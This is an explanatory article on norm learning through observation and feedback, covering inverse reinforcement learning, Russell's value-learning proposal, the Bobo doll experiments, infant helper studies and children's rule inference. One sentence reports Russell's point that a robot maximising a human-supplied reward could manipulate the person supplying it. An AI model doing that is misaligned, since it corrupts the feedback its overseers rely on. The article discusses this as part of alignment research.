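# Learning norms by observing how other people behave and react

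## Observation, direct feedback, and the difference between norms and values

A norm is a community's shared standard for which behaviour is permitted, required or forbidden. Few norms are written down, so newcomers have to learn most of them from the community's members. Members may correct or rate what a newcomer does, or the newcomer may watch how members behave and how they react to one another's behaviour. Children learn norms in both ways, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have built machines that do too.

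A new assistant at a care home might get a handbook that covers fire doors and medication. It doesn't mention that nobody sits in the armchair by the window, or that staff knock and wait even when a resident's door is open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), such a newcomer has to notice that a rule governs some behaviour, infer what the rule is, and find out to whom it applies, when, and what happens to people who break it. The armchair may be off limits only to staff, or to everyone until the resident who likes it comes down at four. Explicit mentoring sometimes helps, but people, especially children, learn much of this without anyone setting out to teach them.

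By noon the assistant has seen eight colleagues knock and a nurse frown at a temp who walked straight in. One colleague has knocked at a door with exaggerated slowness to show the assistant how long to wait. Another has told her off for calling a resident "dear". The frown and the telling-off are sanctions, which are reactions that mark an act as a violation. Sanctions range from body language and open criticism to gossip, ostracism and physical violence.

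### Two questions about any piece of evidence

The assistant's evidence can be classified by whether it is directed at the learner or concerns the learner's own acts, and by whether it consists of behaviour or an evaluation of behaviour.

| | Behaviour | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| **Directed at the learner, or about the learner's own acts** | A colleague knocks slowly to show her how | A colleague tells her off for saying "dear" |
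| **Neither** | Eight colleagues knock in the course of their work | A nurse frowns at the temp |

Third-party observation is learning from the bottom row, which covers behaviour and reactions that are neither about the learner nor addressed to the learner. Direct feedback is the top-right cell, which covers ratings, comparisons or sanctions that people give for the learner's own acts or outputs. The slow knock is a demonstration that a colleague staged for her benefit, so it fits neither category.

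*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) draws different distinctions. It surveys 141 papers and sorts feedback along nine dimensions. One dimension is the person's intent, which may be to evaluate, to instruct, to describe, or none of these. In the paper's example of feedback without intent, the owner of a household robot grimaces at its cleaning or wipes a surface again after it has finished. The owner isn't trying to teach the robot, but the evidence still concerns the robot's own work. Whether a person means to teach the learner and whether the evidence is about the learner's own behavior are therefore separate questions.

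Four cases test the division between direct feedback and third-party evidence. In the first, a company pays someone to read two answers from a chatbot and mark the better one. This is direct feedback because the rater is evaluating the chatbot's own outputs, even if the rater is filling in a form for the company and never thinks of the chatbot as an audience. Comparisons of this kind dominate the training of language models, though Metz and colleagues regard them as a very limited way to tell a machine anything. If a second company trains a different model on the same verdicts, they are third-party evidence for that model, because they concern another system's answers.

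Votes on a forum post are direct feedback to the person who wrote it, but for anyone else who reads the thread they are third-party observation of the evaluative sort. They also differ from the paid rater's verdicts in that voters choose what to judge, whereas the company decides what the rater sees and expects an answer each time. An unsolicited vote probably signals a stronger reaction than one given on request. The absence of votes is hard to interpret, because it may mean quiet agreement or that hardly anyone opened the page.

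An overheard scolding is third-party observation as long as the learner really is a bystander. Repacholi and Meltzoff (2018) describe an "emotional eavesdropping" experiment in which an infant watches one adult express an emotion towards another. Outside the laboratory, it is less certain that the learner is only a bystander. A supervisor who scolds a temp a little louder than necessary, so that the new assistant will hear, is addressing both of them.

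The division between observation and direct feedback is hardest to apply when a person takes hold of a robot's arm and steers it. The person is acting on the robot, so this is not third-party observation. Steering an arm that was at rest shows the robot a movement, but pushing a moving arm off course also implies that the new path is better than the old one, which is close to a rating. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all such signals as choices that a person makes, more or less rationally, from a set of options. For the paid rater, the options are the two answers on the screen. For the person steering the arm, they are all the pushes that the person could have given, and the learner has to guess that set and may guess wrong.

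Jeon and colleagues also distinguish information that people communicate on purpose from information that they leak. Shoes in a neat row by the front door are an example of leaked information, because somebody put effort into arranging them and so wants them that way. The assistant can therefore learn without watching people act, as when it learns something about the armchair from the folded blanket on its seat.

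### What people do and what people approve of

Whether a learner observes behaviour or evaluation matters because a group has two kinds of norm to learn. A descriptive norm is what most people in the group do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. Most of the staff eat lunch in the kitchen, and nobody minds if one of them goes out instead. Most of them also knock, but people mind a good deal if someone doesn't. A newcomer who only counted how many people did each thing would get the same result in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) similarly argues that a purely behavioural account of norms could not distinguish a shared rule of fairness from the collective habit of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people would keep up whatever they expected of others.

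Counting how often people do something can also miss a norm. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik hunted alone and went out of their way not to receive gifts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains this as a way of evading norms of reciprocity that were still in force, since a lone hunter has nobody to share the prey with. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have found few and concluded that no such norm existed, even though people's efforts to avoid situations where it applied were better evidence that it did.

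The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they expect others to follow it and believe that others think people ought to. Observed behaviour is mainly evidence about the first expectation, and observed reactions are mainly evidence about the second. Neither directly shows what people privately think. In interviews that Robyn Dawes reported in 1972, the landlords were all willing to rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would be. A newcomer who asked them about the usual rule would have heard of a restriction that none of them personally supported.

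### Norms and one person's values

Values here are what an individual cares about, and people can follow a norm without valuing it. The assistant may think all the knocking is a pointless fuss and knock anyway, and some norms last for a long time although they are widely unpopular. People can also break a norm they feel bound by. A diner may feel obliged to leave a 20 per cent tip and still walk out without paying it. So following a norm is weak evidence that a person values what the norm protects, and breaking a norm does not prove that the person rejects it.

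This makes inferring a group's norms a different problem from learning one person's values, but reluctant compliance is not the only difference. Norms mostly prohibit actions without ranking the ones that remain, whereas a full account of someone's values would rank them. "Do not wake the residents during the afternoon rest" leaves the assistant equally free to fold sheets, write up notes or drink tea. Some norms require an act, such as helping a resident who has fallen, but these also leave most of the day open. Norms are also properties of groups. A driver wants to arrive alive and may not care whether traffic keeps to the left or the right, so a machine could not infer which side of the road to use even from perfect knowledge of that driver's values.

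Norms may be easier for a machine to learn than values. People find it hard to say what their values are, or even what values are in general, yet most learn the norms of a new workplace within weeks, and others can readily check whether they have. However, a machine that followed every norm might avoid disasters without achieving anything people want. A very capable machine might also find harmful acts that no norm forbids, because no human has ever been able to commit them. Norms also change, so a machine would have to keep learning them.

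In *Alignment is social*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2025) argues that developers should align AI with the changing normative systems of human societies, instead of extracting people's preferences or values and embedding those in the machine. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) build the distinction between norms and individual desires into their artificial agents, which start by assuming that most others comply with a shared set of norms while each pursues its own desires.

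### Reward functions, policies and trajectories

Much of the research on machines expresses values as numbers. A reward function assigns numerical scores to situations or actions to represent what an agent values. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and the agent's actions in them.

Suppose the assistant has to take tea from the kitchen to a resident's room. The route through the lounge takes two minutes, and the route by the corridor takes four. The reward function gives 10 points for delivering the tea, subtracts 1 point for each minute, and subtracts a further *p* points for wheeling a rattling trolley through the lounge while people are asleep there. When people are asleep in the lounge, the lounge route scores 10 − 2 − *p*, and the corridor route scores 10 − 4 = 6. If *p* is greater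 than 2, the best policy is to go through the lounge when it is empty and take the corridor when anyone is asleep there.

A learner who watches others does the same calculation in reverse, inferring *p* from what they do. Suppose the assistant sees a colleague take the corridor around a lounge full of sleeping people. If the colleague chooses well, *p* must be at least 2, but 300 would fit the detour equally well. She also can't tell from one trip whether *p* reflects the colleague's own kindness or a rule of the house. If a dozen colleagues with different temperaments all take the corridor, a rule becomes more likely. If one of them cuts through the lounge and the nurse glares, she learns that at least one other person objects. Researchers call inferring a reward function from observed behaviour inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It is characteristically difficult because many reward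 functions fit the same behaviour, as they do with the colleague's detour.

### Russell's case for learning from behaviour

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long argued that machines should learn what people value by watching what people do. His 2016 talk *AI: The Story So Far* starts from the observation that AI, like economics and control theory, takes objectives as given from outside. A capable machine will achieve even a badly chosen objective, as King Midas got the gold he asked for. Russell proposed building machines whose only objective is to realise human values, but that start out uncertain what those values are. They would then have to find out, and Russell considered human behaviour the best source of information. His later *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which restates the principles of a 2019 book, describes behaviour as the "ultimate source" of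 information about preferences rather than values.

In the 2016 talk, Russell also noted that there is a vast amount of evidence of human behaviour and of human attitudes towards that behaviour. The written version, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017), refers to the stock of text and film about "humans doing things (and other humans reacting)". Russell offered this as a reason to think the approach feasible, and did not develop it into a theory of norms. But a learner of injunctive norms needs the reactions most, and a record of behaviour alone would not include them.

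The argument treats giving a rating as one more kind of human behaviour, so "behaviour" covers both rows of the table, and observation is not ranked above ratings. The 2017 chapter considers the suggestion that a person could give the robot a reward for each thing it does. Russell objects that people may be unable to put an accurate number even on what they have just experienced, and that a robot built to maximise the number could do so by manipulating the person who supplies it. The robot should instead treat the number as evidence, possibly noisy, about what the person prefers. Russell also points out that a robot that only watches its owner make coffee may learn less than one whose owner explains where the spare coffee is.

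Observation can convey norms that ratings miss, because raters only answer the questions somebody thought to ask, and nobody designing a questionnaire for new staff would think to ask about the armchair. But direct feedback can be faster. When her colleague objected to "dear", the assistant learned in five seconds what she might not have worked out from a month of listening.

A learner can also go wrong when its sample is skewed. Russell concedes that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, that their values and circumstances differ, and that some are evil. Their behavior doesn't always show what they want, either, since one player usually loses a chess game without meaning to. Individual lapses may cancel out over many people, but only if those people resemble the community the learner has to live in. Suppose the assistant spends her first month on nights, when staff enter rooms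 without knocking to avoid waking anyone. After watching hundreds of entries, she will have learned the pattern correctly, but when she follows it on her first day shift, she will walk in on a resident who is getting dressed.

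## Vicarious learning in children

The care assistant, as an adult, knows that workplaces have rules and can look for them, but a small child knows far less. Psychologists once doubted that children could learn new behaviour just by watching. Neal Miller and John Dollard proposed in 1941 that children learn to imitate only if someone rewards them for it. In their experiments, a model (the psychologist's word for a person whom others watch) always went to one of two boxes, and the observer got a reward for going to the same one. Bandura (1971), in *Social Learning Theory*, objected that a light marking the right box would have worked just as well. The observers already knew how to walk to a box and learned only which one to choose.

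Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, wanted to know whether children can learn a new behavior when nobody rewards them, corrects them or tells them to watch.

### The Bobo doll experiments

Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961), in *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models*, tested 72 children aged three to five at a university nursery school. A third watched an aggressive adult, a third watched a quiet one and a third watched nobody. The experimenter and a teacher had rated how aggressive the children were in everyday play, and the researchers used these ratings to match the groups.

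Each child sat in one corner of a room, making pictures with potato prints and stickers. In the opposite corner, an adult had a construction set, a mallet and a five-foot inflatable Bobo doll. Some children saw the adult build things quietly for ten minutes and ignore the doll. Others saw the adult build things for about a minute, then sit on the doll and punch its nose, hit its head with the mallet, throw it in the air and kick it about the room, saying things like "Sock him in the nose". The children had no doll of their own, so they could not copy these attacks while they watched.

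The experimenter then took the child to a different building and let the child start playing with some attractive toys. After about two minutes, she said she was keeping them for other children, which was meant to leave every child slightly annoyed. The next room held a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet, dart guns, a tea set, crayons and other toys. The adult model was no longer there. For 20 minutes, observers behind a one-way mirror scored what the child did in each of 240 five-second intervals.

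Bandura and his co-authors expected children to punch a Bobo doll whether or not anyone had shown them how. They had therefore given the adult a peculiar routine that a child would be unlikely to invent, and they scored it separately from ordinary punches. These were the mean scores:

| | Aggressive woman | Aggressive man | Quiet woman | Quiet man | No adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copied attacks, girls** | 5.5 | 7.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
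| **Copied attacks, boys** | 12.4 | 25.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| **Ordinary punches, girls** | 6.3 | 16.5 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 11.7 |
| **Ordinary punches, boys** | 18.9 | 11.9 | 15.6 | 14.8 | 15.7 |

Each figure in the first four columns comes from only six children, so individual figures are imprecise, but the overall pattern is clear. Twenty-two of the 24 children who had seen the attack reproduced parts of it, while most children in the other groups never did anything similar. About a third of the 24 also repeated the adult's harmless remarks, such as "He sure is a tough fella", and no other child did. The groups did not differ reliably in ordinary punching.

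Bandura and colleagues thought that watching the adult may have taught the children the acts and may also have suggested that such behaviour was allowed. The children's routine closely matched the adult's, which is good evidence that they learned the acts by watching. There is less evidence that they learned the behaviour was allowed, which would be closer to learning a norm. Some of the children clearly arrived with norms of their own. One remark about the aggressive woman was "Ladies are supposed to act like ladies", but boys who had watched her performed far more of her attacks than boys who had watched nobody. Copying an act is therefore poor evidence that a child thinks it is proper.

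In a second experiment, published in 1965, Bandura showed children a film of an adult attacking a Bobo doll and varied what happened to the attacker. In one version, a second adult praised the attacker as a "strong champion", according to a textbook from Texas Wesleyan University. In another, the attacker was punished, and in a third, nothing happened. Each child then played alone in a room with a Bobo doll and other toys. The children who had seen the punishment copied fewer of the attacks than those in either other group, according to *Albert Bandura*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso. Psychologists call such an effect vicarious reinforcement, meaning a change in an observer's behaviour after seeing another person rewarded or punished.

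The children who saw no consequence copied the attacks about as readily as those who saw the praise. They may have taken the lack of objection as permission, or they may have had no reason to hold back, and researchers cannot determine which by observing free play.

Free play also cannot show why the punishment mattered, because the children who saw it might have learned less from the film, or they might have learned just as much but not acted on it. Bandura therefore gave every child a second test, in which the experimenter asked the child to demonstrate what the adult had done and gave stickers and juice for each act. Rewards can motivate a child to perform an act, but they cannot make the child remember something they never took in, so if the children who saw the punishment had learned less, they should still have done worse. Instead, virtually all the children reproduced what they had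 seen, whichever version they had watched, according to Macmillan's *Imitating the Actions of Others*, a section of a psychology textbook. A test on which nearly everyone succeeds can hide small differences in learning, but the difference in free play must have come mainly from what the children chose to do.

The children who saw the punishment had learned both how to attack the doll and what can happen to people who do, although they appeared from their behaviour to have learned the least. Punishing someone in public can likewise teach onlookers how to commit the offence.

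A Bobo doll is made to be hit, so the children may only have been playing, or doing what they thought the adults wanted. The 1961 figures partly support this objection. The control group, who had not watched an adult, punched the doll about as often as the other children, which suggests that children punch such a toy anyway. But the control group hardly ever performed the adult's routine, so the finding that children learned by watching still holds. The objection does weaken any conclusion about real violence.

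Compliance is harder to rule out. In 1961 the experimenter, who had invited the adult to join in a game, stayed in the room during the test, though she did paperwork in a far corner. A child could reasonably have taken the adult's ten minutes with the doll as a hint about what to do with it. The 1965 results also fit that reading, since a film in which the attacker is punished hints that the child shouldn't attack the doll. But a child who works out what adults want done with a doll from how a stranger treats it has inferred something close to an injunctive norm, so compliance would itself be an interesting result for the study of norms.

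### Bandura's four conditions

People often do not imitate what they watch, and Bandura explained this by proposing four conditions for imitation. The first is attention, meaning that observers have to notice the features of the behaviour that matter. What they get to see depends largely on the company they keep. Bandura remarked that members of delinquent gangs and of Quaker groups have very different opportunities to learn aggression.

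The second condition is retention. Observers store what they have seen as images or, often more efficiently, in words. Someone who has watched another person walk through a maze can remember the route as "right, left, right, right, left" and repeat it later without picturing the corridors. Researchers can therefore test whether people have learned the route by asking them to describe it, without having them walk it. To test a rat, they have to have it run the maze.

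The next condition is reproduction, which requires the component skills and the physical ability to perform the act. A child may have learned how to drive by watching from the back seat but still be too short to operate the controls. The last condition is motivation. People who have attended to an act, remember it and could perform it may never do so if they expect others to react badly.

Bandura gave rewards a smaller role than Miller and Dollard did. Rewards affect whether people perform what they have learned, and the prospect of a reward can make an observer watch more closely or rehearse more, but Bandura did not think rewards were necessary for learning. In one experiment, children watched a televised model in a darkened room with nothing else to look at, and they learned equally well whether or not they had been promised a reward for correct imitation.

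When a child does not imitate, any of the four conditions may be missing, so an observer can infer little from the lack of imitation alone. The conditions also concern single acts, and do not explain how a child gets from a remembered act to a rule about who should perform it and when.

### Infants watching two other people

The children in Bandura's studies could talk and had years of experience with adults. Infants cannot describe what they saw or reproduce much of it, so researchers measure how long they look, assuming that infants look longer at something unexpected.

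Thiele, Kalinke and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants’ Object Encoding* to study joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and each knows that the other does. In the first experiment, 36 nine-month-olds in Leipzig watched films of a woman who looked back and forth between the infant and a toy. In the comparison films, she looked between the toy and an empty spot to the side. A curtain then hid the scene for three seconds and opened on the same toy in the same place, the same toy in another place, or a different toy.

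The infants looked at a different toy for 4.7 seconds on average when the woman had made eye contact, and for 3.9 seconds when she had not. Eye contact made no difference to how long they looked at a toy that had moved. It seems to have helped them remember which toy they had seen, without improving their memory for everything in the scene.

In the second experiment, another 36 infants watched two women who never looked towards them. Between glances at the toy, the women either faced each other or stood back to back. The infants looked at a different toy for 5.0 seconds if the women had faced each other and 4.0 seconds if they had stood back to back. Again, the effect did not extend to a toy that had moved. Watching joint attention between two strangers had much the same effect as taking part in it. Thiele and colleagues found no significant difference between the two experiments, but with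 36 infants in each, they could easily have missed a modest one.

In the first experiment, the main test on total looking time narrowly missed statistical significance. A second measure, the length of the infant's first look at the toy, gave clear results in both experiments. Earlier research on direct address is mixed, and one team failed twice to replicate the original study with British infants.

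If the effect is real, an interaction can shape what a nine-month-old remembers even when nobody addresses the infant. These infants came from a setting where adults give babies a lot of face-to-face attention, so the ability does not depend on growing up mainly as an onlooker. They remembered what a toy looked like, which is much less than knowing what one may do with it. Learning from other people's interactions becomes more useful in the second year. In research that Thiele and colleagues review, 18-month-olds learned a new word from an overheard conversation if both speakers were attending to the object, but not if one of them was busy with something else.

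### Helpers and hinderers

J. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported in 2007 that by the age of six months, infants judge a stranger by how that stranger treats someone else. To do this, an infant has to work out what the other party is trying to do, see that the stranger's act helps or gets in the way, and prefer one stranger to another for that reason.

In the procedure described by Hamlin (2015) in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, a red wooden circle with large eyes, the Climber, tried twice to get up a steep hill and slid back both times. On the third attempt, either one character pushed it up from below or another pushed it down from above. The infants watched the two scenes in turn until their attention waned, and then an experimenter offered them the two characters. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper, according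 to *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020). Other infants showed no preference between the two characters when an eyeless block that never moved by itself replaced the Climber. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom suggested that the capacity to evaluate individuals by their social behaviour might be "universal and unlearned".

In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012) proposed a simpler explanation. In the original scenes, the Climber bounced up and down after reaching the top. Infants may like bouncing, and they may dislike collisions, which happened in both kinds of scene. On this account, the infants chose the helper because it appeared with the bouncing, not because it helped. When the researchers removed the bounce, 7 of 8 infants preferred a neutral character to the helper. When they moved the bounce to the bottom of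 the hill, after the hindering, most infants chose the hinderer.

Hamlin replied that the Climber in these new scenes had loose pupils, which slid down so that it often looked downhill. It also moved up and down at the same brisk speed, without seeming to struggle. If the infants could not tell that it wanted to reach the top, they could not tell who was helping or hindering it, and might have had only the bouncing to judge by. Hamlin then showed infants aged 6 to 11 months videos from both teams, along with new ones that varied the Climber's gaze independently of the bouncing.

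| Scenes | Eyes fixed uphill | Climber bounces | Infants choosing the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf and colleagues | No | After help | 12 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | No | After hindrance | 4 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | No | After both | 8 of 16 |
| Hamlin, with the 2007 team's videos | Yes | After help | 20 of 24 |
| Hamlin, with the Scarf team's videos | No | After help | 9 of 24 |
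| Hamlin, new videos | Yes | Never | 19 of 25 |
| Hamlin, new videos | No | After help | 12 of 25 |

In Hamlin's data, infants preferred the helper whenever the Climber looked uphill, with or without a bounce, and bouncing alone produced no preference. This is good evidence against the explanation that infants chose the helper because of the bouncing. But the two laboratories got different results from nearly the same scenes (the first and fifth rows), one performed live and the other shown on video. Either the effect of bouncing or the choice measure was less dependable than the original reports implied.

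Later attempts gave more reason for doubt. Schlingloff and colleagues tested 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, using animations from Hamlin's laboratory. Before the test, Hamlin had watched recordings of their pilot sessions and suggested changes. Exactly half the infants chose the helper. Schlingloff and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 26 studies, covering several kinds of scenario, in which about 64 per cent of infants chose the kinder character. Effects were larger in research by Hamlin and collaborators than in research by independent laboratories, and, according to the analysis, some negative results had probably gone unpublished.

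*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports the largest test so far. ManyBabies, a network of infancy laboratories that run the same experiment together, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents and included 567 of them in the analysis, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. The helper was chosen by 49.34 per cent of those who saw a character trying to climb, and 55.85 per cent of those who saw an inanimate object chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other. Excluding nearly half of the infants is a weakness, though smaller studies of this type also lose many. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and their sample was about twenty times the size of the 2007 sample. These results make it hard to believe that more than nine in ten infants prefer the helper on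 the hill, but a weak preference, or one that appears later, remains possible.

Other scenarios may work better. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, used a puppet show in which a bear loses its ball, and one rabbit rolls it back while another runs off with it. Twenty-four 11-month-olds watched at home over a video call. When both rabbits appeared side by side afterward, the infants looked at the helper for 10.1 seconds on average and at the hinderer for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper. This is a strong result for a small sample, and the team had registered its main analysis beforehand. However, it comes from Hamlin's own research group, and infants may look longer at a character without liking it more. Scarf and colleagues had already argued in 2012 that Hamlin's newer scenarios also contained eye-catching events that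 could drive infants' choices. An independent laboratory would have to repeat the ball study with those events balanced.

In Woo and colleagues' second experiment, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once, while the other never changed. Infants looked somewhat longer at the more helpful rabbit by one measure, but only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at it. They also showed no sign of surprise at the change, so they may not have noticed it. In a third experiment, the opposite act came first, and infants showed no preference. Real people are seldom as consistent as the puppets in the first experiment, so an infant who loses track after one exception could learn little about what the adults at home are like.

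The evidence suggests that infants in their first year take in information from interactions that do not involve them, and that by 11 months they probably distinguish a puppet that always helps from one that always hinders. Researchers have not settled whether infants also judge the puppets. Even a firm preference for helpers would not show that infants had learned a norm, because one can like helpful people without thinking that anybody ought to help. To show that, researchers would need to find infants who expect strangers to help, or who object when strangers don't.

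## How children infer rules from what people do

A three-year-old who tells a puppet that it is playing a game wrongly seems to have a standard in mind, so psychologists look for such protests to find out whether a child has inferred a norm. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019) argue in *Eighteen-month-old infants correct non-conforming actions by others* that a child who corrects someone else treats the rule as applying to anybody. Obedience is weaker evidence, because a child may obey only to please adults or to stay out of trouble.

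In 2008, Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported that two- and three-year-olds objected when a puppet broke the rules of a new game, but not when it did the same thing outside the game. However, an adult had taught them the game. In experiments of this kind, the adult usually said something like "This is how daxing goes", so the child did not have to infer that there was a right way to play.

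### One act by a confident adult

In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) tested 64 German-speaking three-year-olds on four tasks with odd objects, without using normative language. In one task, an adult put a wooden block on a polystyrene board and pushed it with a suction cup until it fell into a gutter at the end of the board. The child then had a turn. Afterward, a hand puppet called Max, who had been "asleep" during the demonstration, tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter.

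The adult never named the game or said how it went. With half the children, he used the child's name and made eye contact. With the other half, he was a stranger at a separate table who looked at nobody and talked to himself. Within each half, some children saw him handle the objects as if he knew them well, while others saw him look puzzled and apparently make the action up on the spot. The action itself was always the same. There were 16 children in each of the four groups, and this is how many protested at least once:

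| | Adult seemed to know the objects | Adult seemed to improvise |
|---|---|---|
| **Adult addressed the child** | 15 | 9 |
| **Adult ignored the child** | 14 | 8 |

On average, children protested in 2.47 of the four tasks if the adult had seemed to know the objects and in 1.13 if he had seemed to improvise. Whether he had addressed the children made no difference. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues later examined whether teaching cues make such inferences stronger. Some protests explicitly invoked a norm, such as "No! It does not go like this!", but the researchers also counted plain orders such as "Take the thing!" and pointing at the tool that Max had left out.

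The children also copied the adult more often when he seemed to know what he was doing, so they might have objected only because Max did something different from what they had just done. Schmidt and colleagues checked this by looking only at tasks where the child had copied the adult completely. The children still protested in 70 per cent of these tasks after a confident demonstration and in 42 per cent after an improvised one, so their own copying does not explain the whole difference.

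Even when the adult improvised, the children protested in roughly a quarter of the tasks. The researchers suggested that young children may be "promiscuous normativists", who assume by default that what adults do follows a rule. But in a warm-up before the tasks, Max made obvious mistakes, such as trying to draw with the wrong end of a pencil, and the experimenter encouraged the child to help. The children may have learned from this that Max gets things wrong. The warm-up cannot explain why the adult's manner mattered, since it was the same for every child. But it could explain the protests after improvised acts, which are the experiment's main evidence for promiscuous normativity.

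A later experiment supports the idea more directly. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) found that three-year-olds inferred a norm from an adult's single spontaneous act, even though nothing the adult said or did suggested there was one. The children protested when a puppet then acted differently. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Children overeagerly seeking social rules*, they were finding norms where adults see none.

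### What a protest shows

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023) doubts that these children have any rule in mind. She points out that people and many other animals like what is familiar and find the unexpected unpleasant. A child who has just watched an adult push the block expects to see the same again, so tipping the board is a small, unwelcome surprise. The child may also have learned that adults smile when children copy them, and may feel that Max is about to spoil that. Children may say "No!" and "must" because they learned as toddlers that these words make other people change what they are doing. Heyes adds that the children have seen one person do something once, with nobody approving, which is little evidence of what a community expects.

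Familiarity alone does not explain the 2011 results. All the children had seen the same action equally recently, and Max's alternative was equally new to them, yet children protested about twice as often after a confident demonstration. Heyes could also argue that adults have rewarded children in the past for copying people who act without hesitation, which the 2011 experiment cannot rule out.

Seeing an adult do something once is enough to make a three-year-old object when a puppet does it differently. The child may have inferred a rule, or the protest may come from familiarity and expected reward. Heyes proposes two experiments that could distinguish these explanations. In one, researchers would make the puppet's action as familiar as the adult's. Protests should then fade if they come from familiarity and expected reward. In the other, researchers would first reward children for doing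 the opposite of what an adult does. On the same explanation, children should then start objecting when the puppet copies the adult. A child who has inferred a rule should hardly be affected by either change.

### From what a group does to what its members should do

Children also infer what is proper from the habits of whole groups. Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho introduced children to two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who played with different kinds of toys. The children then evaluated individuals who either followed their group's habits or departed from them, such as a Hibble who played with the Glerks' toys. Children from 4 to 13 thought it was bad to depart from one's own group, according to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*. The tendency weakened with age, and adults did not judge the same way.

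The children inferred an injunctive norm from a descriptive one without seeing anyone react or being told that Hibbles disapproved of the other toys. In BOLD's *Children are little conformists by nature*, Roberts argues that this tendency helps groups hold together and pass on their practices, but can also bias children against individuality and self-expression.

Children make similar judgements about animals, even though no social rule applies to them. *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development* reports on 747 people, both adults and children aged four to nine. The children said it was wrong for a member of a group to behave unlike the rest, whether the group was an invented kind of animal or an invented group of people. Children's apparent special talent for detecting norms may therefore be partly a more general habit of treating typical members of a category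 as correct.

The psychologists Tworek and Cimpian trace the habit of inferring rules from what people do to the way people explain regularities. When asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, someone may cite the beauty of roses and overlook custom or advertising. Giving roses then seems like a good thing to do. The results of five studies with 629 children and adults fit this account.

### Useless steps and the pull of the majority

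Children copy steps even when they can see that the steps achieve nothing. In an experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, an adult got a reward out of a box by a series of actions, some of them pointless. When the box was opaque, both children and chimpanzees copied the whole series. When it was transparent, so that the pointless actions could be seen to do nothing, the chimpanzees dropped those actions but the children kept them. Psychologists call this over-imitation. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker, 2014) reviews later research on it. In that research, people over-imitated more as they got older, even into adulthood, and children sometimes kept the useless steps after experimenters had told them not to and offered an incentive to stop.

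A child who copies an adult by tapping a box before opening it may think the tap is required, want to be like the adult, or suspect that the tap does something. Children sometimes leave out a step when they can see that the adult had a reason for it that does not apply to them. As with the Bobo doll, copying alone is weak evidence that a child has inferred a norm.

Turner and colleagues ran an experiment that compared what a group does with how it reacts. They showed 44 three-year-olds films of five adults getting toys out of three unfamiliar devices. The first four adults used a slow method with unnecessary steps, and the fifth used a method that was more than three times as fast. The children saw the film of the fifth adult twice. In one version, the other four smiled and nodded at the quick method, and one said, "Yes, that's a great way to do it!" In another, they frowned and shook their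 heads, and the same person said, "No, that's not how you do it!" In a third, they did not react. A fourth group of children also saw no reaction, but they watched three adults use the slow method once each and one adult use the quick method three times.

| Reaction to the quick method | Devices, out of three, on which children tried the slow method first |
|---|---|
| Approval | 2.91 |
| Disapproval | 2.81 |
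| None | 2.45 |
| None, with each method shown three times | 2.18 |

The children almost always began with the slow method, even though approval of the quick one should have made it more attractive. The only reliable difference was between the first and last rows, which suggests that repeated demonstrations of the quick method may have had some effect. Turner and colleagues concluded that three-year-olds are guided more by what most people do than by how those people react.

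The design supports a narrower conclusion. When the four adults applauded the quick method, they did not reject their own, and they had looked pleased when their own method produced a toy. A child who concluded that both methods were fine had no reason to switch. A direct test of action against approval would have required adults who disapproved of the method they themselves used, which the researchers thought too unlike ordinary life. When the adults disapproved of the quick method, their actions and reactions both favored their own method. With scores close to the maximum and only 11 children per condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of the reactions. The researchers recorded only what the children did, so some children may have formed a better opinion of the quick method without using it.

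In the study by Turner and colleagues, children watched adults on a screen who could not see what the children were doing. They describe research by Repacholi and Meltzoff in which 18-month-olds held back from copying an act that had made another adult angry, but only if that adult could see them. Reactions may therefore influence children much more when the people who reacted are in the room. In surveys of adults, approval predicts people's attitudes more consistently than common practice does. Turner and colleagues could not say whether the adults differed from the children because of age or because answering a questionnaire differs from opening a box.

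### Expectations before children can protest

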